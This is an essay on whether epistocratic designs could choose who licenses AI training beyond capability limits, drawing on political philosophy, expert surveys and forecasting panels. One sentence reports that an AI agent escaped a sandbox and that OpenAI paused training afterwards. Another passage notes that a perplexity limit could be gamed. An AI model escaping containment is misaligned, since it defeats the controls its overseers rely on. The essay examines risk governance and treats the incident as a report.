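# Choosing who decides on AI catastrophe: can competence be tested, and could citizens accept the test?

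## What would it mean to choose decision-makers on AI risk by competence?

Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power, by law, to people judged to know more. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), took the name from *epistēmē*, the Greek word for knowledge, but the idea is much older. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and John Stuart Mill wanted educated citizens to have extra votes. Most of the modern argument concerns ordinary elections. AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Decisions about it seem at first better suited to epistocracy than elections are, because the subject is technical and a mistake might be impossible to undo. But epistocracy would also be harder to apply to these decisions, because it is unclear who knows more.

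### A decision someone has to make

One such decision is whether a developer may train an AI system beyond an agreed capability limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, chief executive and president of the AI company OpenAI, proposed such limits in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that enough safeguards are in place before it passes each threshold.

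To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier and published the company's figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, a rival developer, replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but noted that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same score could therefore have quite different abilities.

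An auditor with access could check whether a model's score has crossed an agreed line, but it is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found comparable evidence hard to interpret when it studied how far AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, a different question from whether safeguards suffice. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. METR's staff had a high degree of access, but they found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so an outsider can check only part of the reasoning.

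Someone must still make the judgement, and Altman and Brockman do not say who, though they do say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes that they also do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, read the whole piece as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Pachocki wants labs to check each other's safety claims. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

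Suppose a government writes that limit into law. A developer asks to train past it and submits its evidence on safeguards, and some body must approve or refuse the request. Approving it wrongly could contribute to a catastrophe, but refusing it wrongly would also do harm, by holding back a technology that OpenAI credits with helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. Who should sit on that body, or vote for the people who do?

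### From the jury to the electorate

The political philosopher Jason Brennan has a well-known argument for keeping such power away from people who would use it badly. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) describes the version in Brennan's 2016 book, which begins with five imaginary murder trials, each with a different bad jury. The ignorant jury ignores the evidence and refuses to read the transcript. The irrational jury weighs the evidence by wishful thinking or conspiracy theory. The impaired jury tries honestly and fails, perhaps because the case is too complicated for its members. The immoral jury convicts because it dislikes people of the defendant's race or party, and the corrupt jury convicts because someone has bribed it.

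Most people would want a retrial in all five cases, and Brennan infers that defendants have a right to a competent jury. He had already stated the general rule in a 2011 article, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, which uses three of the juries. His "competence principle" holds that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, when the decision to do so was made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made incompetently by a generally competent one, such as a jury that handled every other case well.

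The principle also applies outside courts. Citizens cannot opt out of government decisions, just as defendants cannot opt out of verdicts, and the stakes are high in both cases. Governments already apply the principle roughly to officials, for instance by requiring judges to hold law degrees. Brennan extends it to voters because, in a democracy, they choose the people who wield state power. Voters can have the same faults as the bad juries. Some pay no attention to the issues, vote on wishful thinking, or cannot follow the discussion. Others choose a candidate out of racism, or vote for their own interest at the risk of severe harm to a minority. Brennan concludes that if defendants have a right to a competent jury, citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

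The principle judges how a body decides, regardless of whether its decision turns out to be right. Brennan gives the example of a physician who picks a drug by asking a witchdoctor to read letters in alphabet soup. The patient can object even if the drug happens to be the right one. This makes the principle useful for decisions about AI, where nobody can wait to see which answer was correct. The principle also only rules decision-makers out. Estlund had accused defenders of epistocracy of an "expert/boss fallacy", which is to infer that people who know better have a right to command. A nutritionist may know which diet would be good for someone but still has no right to impose it. Brennan replies that he only needs to show that incompetent people should not be bosses, and he leaves open who should be, if anyone.

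The argument has considerable force when applied to the training decision, because permission to train could expose everyone to a risk that no one can decline. But the example of the impaired jury raises a problem. Its members are honest and attentive but the case is beyond them, and the same might be true of any panel asked whether safeguards will hold against a system more capable than any yet built. A murder trial can usually start again with a better jury. If no competent body exists for the AI decision, the principle counts equally against every candidate, yet the developer will still either train the system or not. The defender of epistocracy then has to argue that some people are less badly placed to judge than others, and that there is a way to tell which. Brennan also reasons comparatively, asking which of two imperfect systems is less unjust, but comparing possible decision-makers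 requires evidence that the jury analogy does not supply.

A group's competence can also differ from that of its members. An electorate full of ignorant voters might still choose well if their errors cancelled out, though Brennan thinks the mathematical models used to support this idea do not fit real democracies.

### The main designs

The simplest way to put epistocracy into law is to require citizens to pass a competence exam before they can vote or sit on a deciding body. Brennan suggests borrowing questions from the American citizenship test or from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Someone would have to write new questions for an exam about AI.

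Plural voting gives everyone a vote and some people extra votes. Mill wanted the extra votes to go to the better educated. Estlund explains that Mill hoped the most numerous class would then have to give reasons to get its way, and that he also thought institutions should recognise some opinions as worth more than others.

A council with a veto works alongside an ordinary elected legislature. It can strike down laws but cannot make any, and in Brennan's version any citizen who passes a competency test may join. This design fits the decision whether to allow AI training fairly well, since the council would need only the power to block permission, though it could not correct a mistaken refusal.

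Under the simulated oracle, everyone votes, gives some demographic information and takes a test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what a well-informed public with the same mix of ages, incomes and so on would have chosen, and their estimate becomes the decision. Brennan calls this weighted voting in *Against Democracy*, an essay in The National Interest. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) calls it modelled democracy in *The case for modelled democracy*.

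The enfranchisement lottery comes from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, who defends it in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (2021). A random sample of citizens goes through training, and only they vote. The scheme treats everyone, however clever, as insufficiently informed before the training.

Brennan distinguishes epistocracy from technocracy, a term he uses for how experts govern (by managing citizens and running large social projects) rather than for who holds power. A licensing board for AI would be epistocratic to the extent that the law made knowledge a condition of a seat. Brennan points out that every modern democracy is already weakly epistocratic by that standard, because all of them bar children from voting. The dispute over the training decision is therefore about how much knowledge the law should demand, and of what kind, rather than whether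 it should demand any.

### Why nobody has a record

Apart from the lottery, each of these designs needs a competence criterion, an observable mark such as a degree, a score or an exam pass that determines who gets power or extra weight. For AI risk, the obvious candidates are domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts have training or professional experience in the relevant field, and here might include machine-learning researchers or security engineers. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where entrants assign probabilities to events, usually in the fairly near future, and the organisers score them against what happens.

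No one has a record of predicting AI catastrophe, because it is an unprecedented risk, a possible harm of a kind that has never happened. More time will not do much to fix this. A weather forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain many times a year, and anyone can count how often it rained on those days. A catastrophe that ended human control would happen at most once, and perhaps nobody would then be in a position to use the forecasters' scores.

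Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of who judges the risk better. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe over the next decade at 1 per cent, another puts it at 10 per cent, and the decade passes safely. The first gave that outcome a probability of 99 per cent and the second 90 per cent, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. An observer who began undecided between them would barely change their view, and the training decision would have come up long before. If the body refuses permission, nobody learns what the system would have done.

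Smaller events do leave records. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running a system safely. People can be good or bad at predicting such incidents or how fast capabilities grow. Any case for choosing decision-makers by their forecasting scores has to assume that this skill carries over to predicting catastrophe.

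### What a criterion has to get right

Kogelmann takes Brennan's criterion of competence for voters to be sound reasoning and knowledge of current events and social science. He objects that an electorate that met this criterion could still vote for racial segregation, so he adds moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it. López-Guerra argues that competence is relative to a task. A mathematician from MIT, for example, is no more competent at single-digit sums than someone with basic training. It is not obvious what the task is in the training decision. Part of it is to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail. Another part is to judge how large a chance of disaster is worth accepting to get new medicines, and someone who is excellent at estimating the risk may have no special insight into that.

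The criterion may also fail to measure what it should. Brennan defends simple civics questions by arguing that the ability to answer them correlates with the social-scientific knowledge that matters. That may be true, but checking a similar claim about an AI exam would require an independent way to identify good judges of AI catastrophe, to see whether they pass, and the missing record makes such a method hard to find. Kogelmann doubts that any exam could detect moral motivation, since people with bad motives would lie. His worry is especially serious for AI, because the people who know most about a new system tend to work for the company that wants permission to train it.

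A criterion of competence might reliably pick out the right people and still give them no authority over everyone else. Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, which Brennan also accepts, makes power over people legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view (roughly, all reasonable ones). In his National Interest essay, Brennan raises the idea of letting citizens choose the definition of competence by democratic vote, since he thinks they have good abstract standards for a president but apply them badly. Such a vote would put a majority behind the criterion, but reasonable citizens who voted against it would still have to live with whatever the chosen judges decided about the developer's request.

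## What would a competent judge of AI catastrophe need to know?

A member of the body that decides on the developer's request has to answer several questions. One is how current AI systems behave. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which researchers can at least partly check on existing models. Another is how likely catastrophe is if the training goes ahead, which requires a forecast about a system nobody has built. The member also has to work out what a refusal would achieve and how much risk is worth accepting. They then have to vote for the answer they reached, even if they lose friends or money by doing so.

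A person could know AI systems well and still misjudge the effect of a policy. Kaplan argues that a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. Models could then become more capable without exceeding the limit. Blocking one developer's system might also achieve little if a rival trained a similar one anyway. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and it says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

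The questions about behaviour, likelihood and policy are factual and have right answers, even if nobody can find them yet. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and acting on the answer takes motivation. Kogelmann's five components of political competence (sound reasoning, knowledge of current events and of social science, moral knowledge, and the motivation to act on it) cover all three areas. But he wrote the list for electorates, so it omits the technical knowledge that a body licensing AI training would plainly need. He also accepts that voters need only be able to choose people who can solve a country's problems, not solve the problems themselves. On that view, a citizen who elects the licensing body needs to know less than someone who sits on it.

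### How much a judge has to understand

Brennan doubts that a couple of days of deliberation could produce competent voters, since most undergraduates do not understand basic microeconomics even after a semester of study. López-Guerra replies that voters do not need that kind of understanding. He distinguishes three standards for what a voter should know about social science. The least demanding requires a voter to know which policies are likely to work, according to the best research. A stricter standard also requires the voter to know why they work. The strictest requires the voter to be able to produce such findings, and so to be something of a social scientist.

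López-Guerra thinks that Brennan wants voters to know why policies work, and that Brennan's own theory doesn't support this requirement. If only outcomes matter, a voter who correctly believes that one policy is better than another will do as well as a voter who can explain why. The "expertise fallacy" is López-Guerra's name for the idea that people must be experts on a subject before they can properly rely on expert knowledge about it. Parents who don't know neurology can still decide competently whether surgery is the best treatment for their child's brain tumour by consulting several neurologists and following their combined advice.

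Voters could do the same. Fifty randomly chosen economics professors could score each candidate's economic plans, and the organisers could give voters the scores. López-Guerra models this on a panel of economists run by the University of Chicago's business school, which assessed the 2017 Republican tax reform in the United States. When responses were weighted by each expert's confidence, only 2 per cent agreed that the reform would promote growth. A voter can understand that result in a few seconds.

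This works well when the experts have a finding to report. On AI catastrophe, they mostly have differing opinions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A citizen given this figure learns that the experts disagree, but still has to decide which of them to believe. The neurologists can also draw on the records of earlier patients.

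A judge may also sometimes need to know why. Suppose experts tell a panel of citizens only that a new model's perplexity is within the agreed limit. That would probably reassure members who know nothing about training, but members who know what the score leaves out would ask what the later training had added. López-Guerra could answer that the experts should report the caveat along with the number. That is a fair answer as long as the experts know which caveats matter and have no reason to omit one, but much of the evidence would come from the developer that wants permission. The citizens would need to understand enough to notice when an answer is missing, though not enough to train a model themselves.

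### Two people who agree on 3 per cent

Even complete agreement about the likelihood of catastrophe might not settle the decision. Suppose a halt (refusing permission) would remove the risk entirely but cause a known harm, such as delaying medicines. If training would lead to catastrophe with probability *p*, going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × loss, where "loss" is how bad the catastrophe would be. A halt is worthwhile when *p* × loss is greater than the harm it causes, or equivalently when *p* is greater than harm ÷ loss.

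Anna and Ben both think *p* is 3 per cent. Anna thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a halt, so her threshold is 1/100, or 1 per cent, and she votes to refuse. Ben thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent, and he votes to approve. A test of their probability estimates would give them the same mark, so it would not help in choosing between them.

Anna and Ben might still disagree partly about facts, such as how many patients would die while waiting for a treatment, or whether humanity could recover from the catastrophe. But they could agree on these facts and still differ over how much weight to give people who might live centuries from now compared with patients who are ill today. An examiner who marked either view as wrong would be testing whether they agreed with the examiner.

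Facts can also make the difference in values irrelevant. At 10 per cent both would refuse, and at half a per cent both would approve, so they disagree only when the probability is between 1 and 5 per cent. The effect of the policy matters as well. If other developers carried on and a halt removed only a quarter of the 3 per cent risk, the reduction would be 0.75 percentage points, which is below Anna's threshold, so she would vote with Ben.

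For López-Guerra, competence at a task is also a threshold. Once people know enough, knowing more does not make them more competent. He adds that voters only have to rank a few options, not measure how good each one is. A member of the licensing body needs to know even less, only whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the limit they would accept. If an adviser can say only that it is between 2 and 20 per cent, Anna already knows enough to refuse, but Ben needs a better estimate because his limit of 5 per cent falls inside that range. How much factual knowledge makes someone competent therefore depends partly on their values, and an examiner who sets a single pass mark has to assume some view of how much risk is tolerable.

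Reasonable-looking thresholds can differ by far more than a factor of five. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that can do all economically valuable work. In one of their cases this AI raises economic growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year. They write the welfare from a level of consumption *c* as (*c*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where θ measures aversion to risk. The tolerable risk of extinction then falls steeply as θ rises:

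| Risk aversion (θ) | Tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 (the formula becomes log *c*) | about 45 per cent |
| 1.5 | about 0.28 per cent |
| 2 | about 0.001 per cent |

The drop is so large because, when θ is above 1, welfare cannot rise past 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Even enormous growth therefore cannot make up for more than a small chance of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave, but warn that attitudes to ordinary consumption may be a poor guide to attitudes to extinction. Better data on behaviour would not fully settle which value to use, because someone would still have to decide whose attitude to risk should count. The choice of judges could decide this by accident. Growiec and Prettner expect a few people, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, to make the real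 decision, and suspect that they have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. If a test of knowledge about AI selected people like them, it would also select their tolerance for risk.

Some regulators have already had to quantify tolerable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, whose limit works out at a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely. Anna and Ben's rule, which multiplies probability by loss, would require it to be only ten times less likely if each death counted equally. Someone who favoured the Dutch approach would object to how they both reason, which is also a disagreement about values.

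Some evidence suggests that values divide people less in practice than they divide Anna and Ben. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about, for example, how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

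If that pattern holds more widely, a test that picked out good forecasters would settle much of the argument. But podcast guests are an unusual sample, and they often left their values unspoken, so the models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. Anna and Ben could also both sincerely call extinction unacceptable and still stop at different probabilities of it.

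Questions of fact and questions of value could be given to different people. Under values-only voting, which Brennan counts as a form of epistocracy, citizens vote on broad goals and officials work out how to reach them. Citizens could set the tolerable risk at 2 per cent, and experts could estimate whether a training run would exceed it. But an expert who thought 2 per cent too strict could report a risk of 1.9 per cent when their honest estimate was 2.5, and nobody could prove it.

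### The will to act on the answer

Kogelmann thinks an exam could test most of his five components. Examiners can ask ordinary questions about current events and social science, and psychologists already have tests of reasoning. Moral knowledge is harder to test, because moral experts disagree. Examiners could instead check how well people reason about moral problems, and assume that people who reason well about them know more about morality. Motivation is the exception, since anyone who wants power would answer yes to a question such as "Do you always try to act justly?"

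Conduct can be almost as hard to interpret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His company still builds frontier AI. The paper says that developers who worry about catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem, and a developer might reasonably believe that stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. A developer who just wanted to win could give the same explanation, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two apart.

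A defender of epistocracy might look for a proxy, a trait that goes along with good motives and is easier to observe. Kogelmann mentions studies of whether ethics professors behave better than their colleagues, which looked at things like giving to charity, donating blood and calling one's parents. These are loose signs at best, since people also give to charity to reduce their taxes, and some good people have nothing to give. His main objection is that any proxy would become less reliable once the state used it. Suppose volunteers do tend to have good motives, so the state gives the vote to people who pass an exam and volunteer enough hours a month. People who want the vote for other reasons will start to volunteer, and after a few elections volunteering will no longer indicate much about motives. Keeping the criterion secret would prevent this, but Kogelmann thinks it deeply objectionable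 to exclude citizens without telling them why.

Kogelmann argues that people might volunteer for hours each month to get a single vote, even though it will almost certainly change nothing. Many people vote to express support, he says, much as fans spend a great deal of time and money cheering for a team. His objection is stronger for a small body that licenses AI training, because a seat on it would carry real power and a developer would have a lot to gain from the right member. A proxy based on what people did before anyone announced the rule would be harder to fake, but it would only work for the first round of appointments. A ban on owning shares in AI companies would probably be more useful, because it would remove one common reason for bad motives, though it would not identify good ones.

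Brennan answers that most voters are already well motivated, citing research that people tend to vote for what they see as the national interest rather than their own. The philosopher Piero Moraro had objected that this generosity depends on the size of the electorate, because people can vote their conscience at little risk to their own interests when one vote hardly matters, and epistocracy makes each vote matter more. Kogelmann rejects the objection because, in one experiment, a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the outcome was low enough to lead some otherwise selfish people to vote morally, and no voter in a national electorate would have odds that high. But a member of a nine-person licensing board would have a 27 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote if the other members were each equally likely to vote either way, and the chance would stay above one in eleven until the board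 had about 80 members. Moraro's objection therefore applies to a small expert panel even if it does not apply to an electorate.

Kogelmann disputes Brennan's evidence instead. Many of the studies Brennan cites are about opinion polls or perceptions of the economy rather than votes, and several found that partisanship or racial prejudice explained people's views better than self-interest did. Kogelmann imagines a voter, Bertha, who knows that a candidate's racist policies are wrong but votes for him because he would be good for the national economy. Her vote is immoral even though it isn't selfish. A member of the licensing body could make a similar mistake by approving a dangerous system to keep their country ahead of a rival, when most of the people put at risk would live elsewhere. Brennan's reply eases the fear that voters only look after themselves, but it does not show that they vote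 morally.

The reply that Kogelmann finds most promising is that epistocrats could select people for the four components other than motivation, and accept that some of them will have bad motives. Such a group would not be ignorant, irrational or unable to understand the problem, so it would avoid three of the five faults in Brennan's juries. Kogelmann objects that the number of possible faults doesn't show how dangerous a group is. A car with two defects that each cause a crash once in a hundred trips is more dangerous than a car with five defects that each cause a crash once in ten thousand trips.

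Kogelmann suggests two ways in which partly competent voters could do worse than the whole electorate. First, knowledgeable people tend to be more partisan, and they might also have weaker moral motivation. Second, they might be no more selfish than anyone else but come mostly from one group. Brennan himself expects that the people who passed an exam in the United States today would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed and male, and such an electorate could favour its own interests. Turnout is uneven in a democracy too. In the 2020 US election, 70.9 per cent of eligible white voters cast a ballot, against 58.4 per cent of other eligible voters. But people who stay at home can still vote next time, and Kogelmann thinks this possibility restrains politicians in a way that people without a vote can't.

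Kogelmann thinks the evidence needed to tell which system would commit injustice more often does not yet exist. But his point about restraint bears on how to set up a licensing body for AI. If an elected legislature could dismiss the body's members, citizens who failed the test for a seat would still have some power over those who passed. The members would then have a reason to consider the public's tolerance for risk as well as their own, though a government in a hurry could also replace them more easily.

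## Do credentials identify the people who understand AI risk?

A legislature could most easily fill the licensing body by appointing people with credentials, such as a doctorate in machine learning or a senior research post. Few legislators or citizens could check for themselves whether such a person is right about AI catastrophe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls people in this position novices. He asks how a novice could justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree and the novice lacks the time or ability to become an expert.

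He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A credential is therefore only one piece of evidence, and a novice may need the rest to tell how much it is worth.

Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in a field and the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert only has to know the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, the optimist and the pessimist about extinction, are presumably both experts on AI risk in the weak sense. They can't both be right about whether people can keep control of superintelligence, so at least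 one of them is not an expert on that question in the strong sense. A doctorate is decent evidence that someone is an expert in the weak sense, but the licensing body needs experts in the strong sense.

### Listening to the arguments

An expert's argument can include statements that a novice understands but cannot verify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of the dangers of its models, includes the claim that expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is low. A legislator can easily understand that claim without knowing whether it is true.

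Public debate has the same difficulty. Koçak and colleagues describe how LeCun and Yampolskiy reasoned in podcast interviews. LeCun argued that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. A novice can confirm that spam filters work fairly well and that complex software has bugs, but cannot judge whether either comparison fits superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

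Goldman suggests that a novice can judge experts indirectly, by watching them debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more, even without understanding the rebuttals. He warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. The method also needs a lopsided debate, and on AI risk both sides have had answers ready for years. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and barely converged, so a legislator who watches one day of hearings is unlikely to see either side win.

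### Counting the experts

A legislator might instead go with the majority. Goldman thinks this is often a mistake, and he uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to show why. Let H be the hypothesis that a developer's safeguards are too weak. A novice who learns that expert X believes H should multiply the odds on H by this ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

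Suppose the ratio is 3 and the novice starts at even odds. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply again, by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, this ratio is also 3, so the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. But if Y repeats whatever X thinks, Y would have agreed whether or not H was true. The ratio is then 1, and the novice should stay at 75 per cent no matter how many others also repeat X's view.

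In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues that an opinion adopted from someone else can still add evidence. This has some merit, because if an expert chose carefully whom to follow, that choice is some evidence that the person followed is reliable. But surveys of AI researchers rarely record who worked out their own view of catastrophe, who adopted a colleague's, and how carefully they chose that colleague.

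The newest large survey shows a further problem with counting. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest number so far. They asked each researcher to name their single biggest worry about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. The website Intelligibberish took this to mean that public discussion is badly miscalibrated, in *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

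That conclusion goes too far, because the question asks for a single greatest worry. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance might still name disinformation, which is already happening. The 3 per cent is therefore compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 38 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or higher. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. A legislator could find a majority for either side by choosing which question to ask.

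The responses in the newer survey are also older than its publication date suggests. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the researchers responded in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the participants, 71 per cent had doctorates, so the sample does not lack credentials.

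### What a standing panel found

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these faults because it asks the same people precise forecasting questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would be most likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

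On many questions, panelists give a range as well as a central forecast. Murphy and colleagues used these ranges to work out how much of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty (49 per cent) and how much from disagreement between experts (51 per cent). For example, when experts were asked what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of them said more than half, and another quarter said less than 10 per cent.

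The panelists' fields explained almost none of this. As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance would produce about 20. A legislature that appointed only economists would therefore get roughly the same average forecast as one that appointed only computer scientists, but its forecast could be very different depending on which economists it picked.

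This finding covers the speed and spread of AI, such as its share of electricity use or working hours, and does not show that the same groups agree about catastrophe. An economist and a computer scientist could give the same forecast for data centres in 2030 and still disagree about whether a more capable system would stay under control.

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from its first, in the summer of 2025. Panelists had to say how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level for people who answered both times:

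| Group | Summer 2025 | April to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, though, with 74 per cent staying within one point of their earlier forecast.

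This convergence may be a sign that the experts were right all along, but both groups could also have been reading the same news and the same commentators, which is Goldman's worry about dependence. The scale also measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so a cure for every disease and the loss of human control could both score 10. In the same wave, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

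### Which field's credentials?

On questions closer to the training decision, people with strong credentials hold views that would lead them to opposite votes. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that these systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says that AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said that the kind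 of AI they are building could kill billions of people in the next few years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, fit neither description. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a way to shorten them. They also take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, and have started to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

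Their position matters for the licensing body because they want a broad set of defences, centred on society's resilience, with the alignment of AI models as only one part. They criticise people who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. Someone who agreed with them would probably see less at stake in any single training run than someone who holds the superintelligence perspective. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton and one of LEAP's authors, so a rule strict enough to exclude him from the body would also exclude many of the people he disagrees with.

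A legislature could instead choose people by field. Machine-learning researchers know how models work, and safety researchers study how people could lose control of them. Economists can estimate what a delay would cost, and risk analysts have methods for estimating the chance of rare accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. The body could use all of these, but the fields do not agree on how much each should count. Machine-learning and safety researchers, for example, could each have a valid objection to the other's judgment. A machine-learning researcher might say that people who already fear catastrophe are more likely to go into safety research, so their agreement that AI is dangerous proves little. A safety researcher might answer that many of their critics have never studied the arguments, and could cite *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which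 found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

Goldman's account of credentials explains why a novice can't settle this by looking at diplomas. Established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the field treats as fundamental. A credential therefore reflects agreement with those methods and beliefs, and is worth only as much as they are. Goldman would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists were more numerous, and a degree awarded by creationists would not change that. He also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

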